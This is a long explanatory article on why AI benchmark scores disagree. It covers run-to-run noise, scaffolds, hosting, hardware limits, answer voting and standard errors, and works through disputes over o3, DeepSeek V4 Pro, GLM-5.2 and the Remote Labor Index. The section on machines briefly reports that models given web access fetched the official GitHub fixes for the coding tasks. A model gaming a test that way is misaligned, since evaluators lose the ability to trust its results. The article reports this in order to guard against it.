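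Even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always give the same answer, small rounding differences in the computation can change a word, and an agent may then take a different path. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a Django task began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Across the 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

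### Scaffolds

Epoch AI found that scores differed between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, it concluded that the scaffold affects the score as much as the model's ability does. But most scaffold comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so some of the difference may be normal variation between runs.

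Liu and Han (2026) separated the two in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning models with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three coding scaffolds, also called harnesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the four models they tested on a large set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which excluded the 45 hardest. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is from a rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
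|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve possible comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model. In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

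The choice of scaffold still had a large effect on some models, and the same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

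These results suggest that Epoch AI's gaps of 11 and 15 points are unusually large for recent models. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark on which one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while the scores of twelve models in a single scaffold varied by 16.8 points. Older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold.

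Scaffolds differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks their agents solve. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. If an evaluator caps the number of tokens, an agent in a scaffold that uses more of them may run out before it finishes.

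### A common scaffold or the best one

The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI recommends a standardized scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for finding the limit of what a model can do. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Both scores are legitimate, but an evaluator ranking models would compare the 45.9% with other models' scores in the same scaffold. To estimate how many of these tasks the model can pass, an evaluator would use the 55.4%, which a better scaffold might raise further.

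Testing models in the same scaffold equalizes the conditions, but any scaffold suits some models better than others. In Liu and Han's first runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen3.8-27B by 3.4 points when both used mini-SWE-agent and by 12.8 points when both used OpenCode. A ranking from one scaffold is therefore most reliable when the gaps between models are large. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first on SWE-bench Verified with 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%, a gap of four tasks out of 500 with both models in mini-SWE-agent.

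Fitting the scaffold to each model risks adaptive overfitting, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the scaffold until the score stops rising is selecting on the test. The result is also harder for others to reproduce unless they can obtain the same software. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 by using Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

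Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and when Epoch AI checked the effect on GPT-5 Mini, the change was only 0.1 points.

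### Hosts and interfaces

Anyone can download an open model, but many evaluators pay a company to run it for them. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with four runs for each combination, and found that every model's score depended on the host. The faults included:

- hosts that rejected requests because of rate limits
- empty or incomplete answers
- limits on answer length that were lower than advertised, or too low for the test (gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens)
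- a setting for reasoning effort that never reached one host, so that low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. If 5% of requests fail even after the retries, a model that would have scored 80% scores 76%. For its published results, Epoch AI normally reruns the test until no errors remain, so the experiment measures how unreliable the hosts were, not how inaccurate Epoch AI's published scores are. Hosts had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which is a problem for outside evaluators because demand for their results is greatest just after a release.

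The interface an evaluator uses to send requests can also affect scores. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. Tau-bench also needs a second language model to play the customer, and the choice of that model affects the score.

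Using the developer's own service avoids many of these faults, but evaluators with a private test may not want to send it their questions.

### Machines

When an agent writes and runs programs, its computer's memory limit can determine whether a solution works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed temporary excesses.

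Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%. The model's score still changed by no more than chance could explain (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

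Removing the limit altogether reduced infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use methods that would otherwise have failed. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The total gain from strict limits to no limits was 6 points (p < 0.01).

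The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Three points is a sensible minimum for coding tests, but the 6-point gap shows that it is not always enough.

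Evaluators also have to match internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### Test-time compute and combined answers

One model can have several accurate scores on the same test because evaluators combine its attempts in different ways. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs give three scores for each agent:

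| Agent | Average for one attempt | At least one of five attempts passes | All five attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If a model solves a task with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and all of them succeed with probability pᵏ. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% in all five. The real figures are much closer together because the model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

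Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it relies on the grader to identify the successful attempt. This is suitable when users can check each result themselves. A score that requires every attempt to succeed is more relevant when a single failure would be serious.

Best-of-n methods generate n answers to a problem and submit one. Majority voting, for example, submits the most common answer, so it helps most on problems where the model's wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts. A vote over 64 attempts will almost certainly pick the right answer if the wrong answers are all different, but it will usually pick a wrong answer if the other 60% of attempts all make the same mistake.

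The AIME scores that xAI published for its Grok 3 models in February 2025 show how voting can change a ranking. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% with a vote over 64 attempts and 77.3% with one attempt. Grok 3 mini scored 90.8% and 82%, so the smaller model scored higher with one attempt but lower with voting. An OpenAI employee pointed out that xAI compared the voting scores with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini. That score is lower than both Grok voting scores but higher than both single-attempt scores.

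The method of choosing among a model's answers also affects its score. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three candidate programs for each of 100 programming problems. When each model judged its own candidates, the submitted program was correct in 376 of the 500 cases. When the researchers submitted the candidate that passed the most public examples, the number rose to 453. Sometimes the judge failed to name a usable program, and submitting the first candidate in those cases would have raised 376 to 437. The candidates were the same each time, so the selection rule alone caused these differences of up to 15 points.

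#### Larger budgets

An evaluator can also let a single attempt run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Each attempt could use up to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, where about 1 million is typical, and 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, where 64,000 is typical. Scores on both tests kept rising well beyond the typical budget. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress.

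The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, also let models submit repeated answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. That feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but less so for a research question whose answer nobody knows. Scores with and without feedback therefore measure different things, even at the same budget.

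There may be no natural stopping point. On hacking tasks, the institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 1 million to 8 million tokens adds 9. Some models benefit more than others, and *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that rankings can reverse as the budget changes. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against computing used and comparing models over the same range.

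### The standard error of a difference

Even with identical set-ups, two scores can differ by chance. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both models answer the same questions, this formula usually overstates the uncertainty. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is

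SE(A − B) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the number of questions that only A gets right, c is the number that only B gets right, and n is the total.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 380, a lead of 4 percentage points for A. Both solve 355 tasks, only A solves 45, only B solves 25, and neither solves the other 75. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the evaluator runs each model five times, gets the same average scores, and finds that half the variance in the paired comparison came from variation between runs.

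| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as separate samples | 2.6 points | −1.1 to 9.1 points |
| Pairing by task | 1.7 points | 0.7 to 7.3 points |
| Pairing by task, five runs each | 1.3 points | 1.5 to 6.5 points |

Pairing turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence that A is better at tasks of this kind. But it requires results for each task, and developers often publish only the total. The interval is also valid only if both models had the same set-up. If A's developer had removed the memory limits and B's had not, that difference could account for A's whole lead.

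Small tests can detect only large differences between models. In an example from Miller, two models answer 198 questions. Their chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. If each model answers each question once, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the evaluator would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points, and more answers would lower that figure only slightly.

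Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs when considering only variation between runs. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. That many runs is enough to compare the agents on the 500 tasks tested, but finding out which is better on similar tasks also requires testing them on more tasks.

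#### Related questions and small tests

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much related questions add to the uncertainty of scores on GSM-Symbolic, whose problems come from templates. The score's standard deviation between samples was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the problems were unrelated contained the true score only 51% of the time.

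A standard formula from survey research predicts the size of this effect. With m problems from each template and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.8. The measured increase was larger, about 3.5, partly because the 100-template sample included so many of the available templates that its score varied unusually little. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified are much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

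The usual formulas also become unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 independent questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a model gets 20 out of 20. The standard error is then zero, which implies complete certainty. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval,

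(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For small tests with related questions or paired models, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible true scores and narrow it using the results.

### Epoch AI's check of developers' GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own and found no significant differences. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score and called the result significant if it was above 1.96 or below −1.96. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, 1.2 points above Epoch AI's score. Epoch AI's standard error was 2.2 points, so the result was 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.5. The largest result for any model was 1.0.

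The test could reliably detect only large exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a difference had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test would miss a 3-point exaggeration about four times in five.

OpenAI and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so their scores can be compared more precisely than Epoch AI's standard error suggests. Most of that error reflects uncertainty about which questions are on the test, and this cancels out when the questions are the same. For GPT-5, Epoch AI's figures imply that variation between runs accounts for only about 1.4 points of error in a single run and 0.3 points in an average of 16. If OpenAI ran the test once, a difference of 1.2 points is unremarkable. If it also averaged 16 runs, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which would suggest that the two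 set-ups were not quite the same.

The seven scores that developers published themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1. Developers may have had a small advantage, perhaps from better settings or choosing a good run. This is a rough estimate from one model per developer on one test, but it makes large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond unlikely for these models. It also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that there was no sign of developers using majority votes to raise their scores.

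The ten-point gap between Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI's 55% is an exception. Chance is a poor explanation for it, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points even if all the uncertainty in a single run came from variation between runs. Leaked questions don't explain it well either, since they would have raised both scores. Overfitting could produce such a gap only if Anthropic had tuned its prompt or settings to the test, and an ordinary difference in set-up could produce it just as well.

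## Capability results that conflict, worked through

An unexplained gap like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet invites suspicion, but it is more useful to check the possible causes in order:

1. Did both evaluators test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards?
2. Did they use the same questions or tasks?
3. Did they use the same prompt, scaffold and computing budget, and combine the model's attempts in the same way?
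4. Is the gap larger than chance would produce?
5. If the claim combines several benchmarks, did both sides choose the same ones?
6. Could leaked answers or repeated selection have raised one side's score more than the other's?

Contamination is the last cause to check because leaked answers usually raise every evaluator's score, so they are unlikely to cause a gap unless the evaluators used different questions or different versions of the model. The earlier checks also take less work, since published documents and a short calculation are often enough. Several causes may contribute to one gap, so it helps to estimate how many points each could explain.

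*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards complicated outside tests of Claude Fable 5. When a safeguard flagged a prompt sent through the developer interface, the model refused to answer. Evaluators could then count the task as a failure or send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Counting those tasks as failures could lower a score by up to 8 points, while using the fallback produces a score for a mixture of two models.

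### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had since changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute.

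| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Token limit per problem | Undisclosed | Probably 100,000 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

The figure of 100,000 tokens is an inference. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly exceeding it.

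The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error is 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.7 points, so the 15-point gap gives z = 15/3.7 ≈ 4.1. If the true scores were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 20,000 comparisons.

The change in problems could explain part of the gap. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 solved problems out of 180. If all 180 had stayed in the private set, o3 would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if it had failed every one of the 110 new problems. The minimum could be slightly lower because Epoch AI moved ten problems into a public set.

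The effect of the model version is harder to estimate because outsiders could not test the December version of o3. But OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and the lower one matches Epoch AI's result. OpenAI also reported 32% for the smaller o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. A change to o3 between December and April would not explain the gap for o3-mini.

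The difference is therefore probably mainly due to OpenAI using a larger computing budget, a better scaffold or several attempts per problem. McFadyen and colleagues later found that FrontierMath scores kept rising well beyond a million tokens, so a limit of 100,000 could easily have lowered o3's score. The 25% may have been accurate for OpenAI's setup, but it was a poor guide to the results users would get.

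#### OpenAI's funding and access

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to most of the solutions gave people another reason to distrust the higher score. Epoch AI could not disclose this involvement until OpenAI gave permission, shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain the company's access to the problems. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have told them more.

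This was a good reason to want an independent test, but training on the solutions doesn't explain the gap well. If the released o3 had memorized answers, it would have scored higher in Epoch AI's test too. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 53 of the 290 problems. If o3 had solved 25% of the other 237 and none of those 53, it would have scored 20%, twice what Epoch AI measured.

Access could have raised only OpenAI's score if the company had tried many prompts and scaffolds on the problems and reported the best result. With a true score of 10% on 180 problems, picking the best of 27 equally good set-ups would add about 4.5 points. Adjusting the set-up after each result could add more, although some of that gain might carry over to new problems.

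OpenAI's access probably did more to distort comparisons with rivals. Epoch AI could not share the problems and answers with other companies without OpenAI's written permission, so rivals could not tune their set-ups in the same way. Comparing o3's 25% with their 2% may therefore have exaggerated its lead.

#### Where scores stand now

The dispute matters little for judging current models. Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so neither old score is directly comparable with new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected Tier 4, the score a model would get by solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

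In September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4. AI models had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

The same model scored 3% on the 68 unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), which gave five models a budget of $300 per problem. The other four models scored zero. The 98% and the 3% do not conflict, because they fail the second check. One test uses problems whose answers mathematicians already know, while the other requires new results.

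### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own data as showing that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But in CAISI's tests, published in May, V4 performed at the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

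These claims are about general capability rather than one score, so they depend on how each side chose its benchmarks and combined the results.

#### CAISI's item response model

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

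pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its capability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the results. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can compare models that were given somewhat different tests. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

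The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the model with the higher capability has the same odds advantage on every task. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds, so

odds ratio = 10^(gap/400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. What this means in percentages depends on the difficulty of the task:

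| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Easy tests therefore reveal little about the gap. The ratio also applies to individual tasks, not average scores. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times V4's. Average scores are closer together when a test includes many tasks that are easy or nearly impossible for both models.

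CAISI calculated V4's lag in months by comparing the model's capability with the trend among leading American models. If 460 points correspond to eight months, the frontier was rising by about 57 points a month. V4's margin of error of 28 points would then amount to about two weeks, so chance in its score can't explain the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight.

#### The choice of benchmarks

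In CAISI's scores, V4's lag depends heavily on the type of task. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not made public, an agent rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a version that only a few outsiders may have seen.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
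|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 96% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Overall capability | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

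As DeepSeek's data suggested, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at science and mathematics. But it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report left out these three tests, so the conflict fails the fifth check. Both sides could have reported accurate scores and still reached different conclusions about how far behind V4 was.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not use the results to pick tests that made V4 look bad. This makes its overall estimate more convincing than one based on benchmarks a developer chose for its own announcement. One of CAISI's charts is less balanced, because it shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only the CAISI tests where V4 lagged.

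A set of tests committed to in advance can still be the wrong set. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test V4 took, counted as much as the three mathematics contests together. A buyer who mainly wants help with mathematics could reasonably give that field more weight and would find a shorter lag. The statistical model also gives each system a single capability value across all fields, which only roughly describes a system that matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics but not in hacking.

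#### Did V4 overfit to public tests?

V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but only 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar overall score, dropped slightly more, from 73% to 41%. Compared with this reference model, V4 has no extra drop that would suggest DeepSeek trained on the public test or tuned its model to it.

The four models' scores also span a wider range on PortBench (37 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (8 points). Faulty tasks and memorized fixes may bring the scores closer together on SWE-bench Verified. A weaker model's score can therefore drop much more than a stronger one's from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench, even if the weaker model hasn't overfitted more.

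The comparison could miss a moderate amount of overfitting. V4's standard errors are 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 on PortBench. If GPT-5.4 mini's are similar, V4's SWE-bench Verified score could be inflated by up to about 15 points more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Both models may also have gained from leaked SWE-bench fixes, which the comparison would not reveal.

The other results don't suggest that V4 gained more from public tests than GPT-5.4 mini did. V4 led by about 3 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on the mathematics contests, and it also led by 3 on PortBench, the private test. If V4's public scores had been unusually inflated, it should have lost its lead on PortBench.

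#### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

A serious fault in CAISI's installation is unlikely to explain why V4 did worse in CAISI's tests. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. Matching that score is weaker evidence that the agent tests ran properly, because GPQA Diamond involves no tools and no long series of actions.

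For the agent tests, CAISI used a simple scaffold and capped each attempt at 500,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the hacking challenges, counting some tokens more heavily than others. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The shared scaffold and limits may also have suited some models better than others. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest.

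CAISI's independence is also open to question because it is a US government body comparing American models with a Chinese competitor. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check one of the results that most hurt V4. But CAISI chose its tests in advance and reported some findings in V4's favor, which are reasons to doubt that it set out to belittle the model. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI could address the concern more directly by publishing results for each PortBench task or letting a third party run the test.

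Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary too. First Proof (2026) cites a lag of about four months, which Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026. First Proof's own October test of research mathematics suggests a longer lag. A system built on Kimi K3, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, solved none of the ten problems, and expert reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The system cost about $2,000 to run, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, so budget was not the obstacle.

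These estimates cover different models and tasks, so they neither confirm nor refute CAISI's eight-month estimate. But First Proof's result shows that a high score on contest mathematics, such as V4's 96%, is weak evidence of a model's ability to do research.

### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The results differ partly because Z.ai's claim was about coding and CAISI's was about overall capability. On hacking, for instance, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

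They disagreed about how close it came to the leading closed models. The table gives CAISI's coding scores with their standard errors.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 26.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 9.5 |
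| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 3.0 |

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, or 3.2 standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It also trailed by 12 points on the public test, so overfitting to SWE-bench Verified cannot be the main reason CAISI disagreed with Z.ai. GLM-5.2's score fell 7 points more than Opus 4.8's between the public test and PortBench, with a standard error of about 6.5, which is weak evidence that its public score was more inflated.

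The two tests also rank the American models differently. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Repairing existing code and translating whole programs seem to require somewhat different skills, and CAISI's scaffold may suit one model better than the other. Z.ai also assumed similar token use in its claim, so the difference could depend partly on the token budget.

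CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a compressed format that stores the model's numbers with less precision, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI checked that compression had not harmed the model by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It tested the American models in the table with their system-level safeguards turned off. This helps reveal what the models can do, but the public versions might refuse some tasks and score lower.

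#### The mathematics prompt

For the mathematics contests, CAISI used a prompt published by Z.ai, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

A fall of 5–10% is more than the difference between most of the models. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mock AIME, ahead of V4's 97.1%. Such a fall would have put it at roughly 89–94%, behind V4. The prompt may have improved the model's reasoning or only made its final answers easier to grade, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

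CAISI probably didn't retest the other models with Z.ai's prompt. The July scores for V4 and GPT-5.5 match those from May on all three contests, after rounding. To rank models, CAISI would have to give each one its developer's preferred prompt, or try the same set of prompts on all of them.

This choice probably had little effect on the conclusion about overall capability, since all five models in CAISI's July comparison scored at least 95% on each of these contests. But it makes careless testing a less likely explanation for CAISI's low ranking of GLM-5.2, because for mathematics CAISI used the set-up that favored the model.

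### Anthropic's Remote Labor Index table

Developers also publish scores for rivals' models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported results for the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The index has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and a typical one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The top score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index.

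The index's maintainers have published scores for earlier models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These scores are for different models, so they fail the first check and can't confirm or contradict Anthropic's. They make rapid progress plausible, but for Anthropic's result to be right, Fable 5.2 would still have to be more than twice as successful as Fable 5.

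If Anthropic ran all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 99 and GPT-6 Astra on about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The method of judging could matter much more than chance. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The AI judge ranked models well but greatly exaggerated their success, partly because it had trouble inspecting files in professional software. A score from an AI judge with the same bias would need to be divided by two or three to be comparable with the maintainers' scores.

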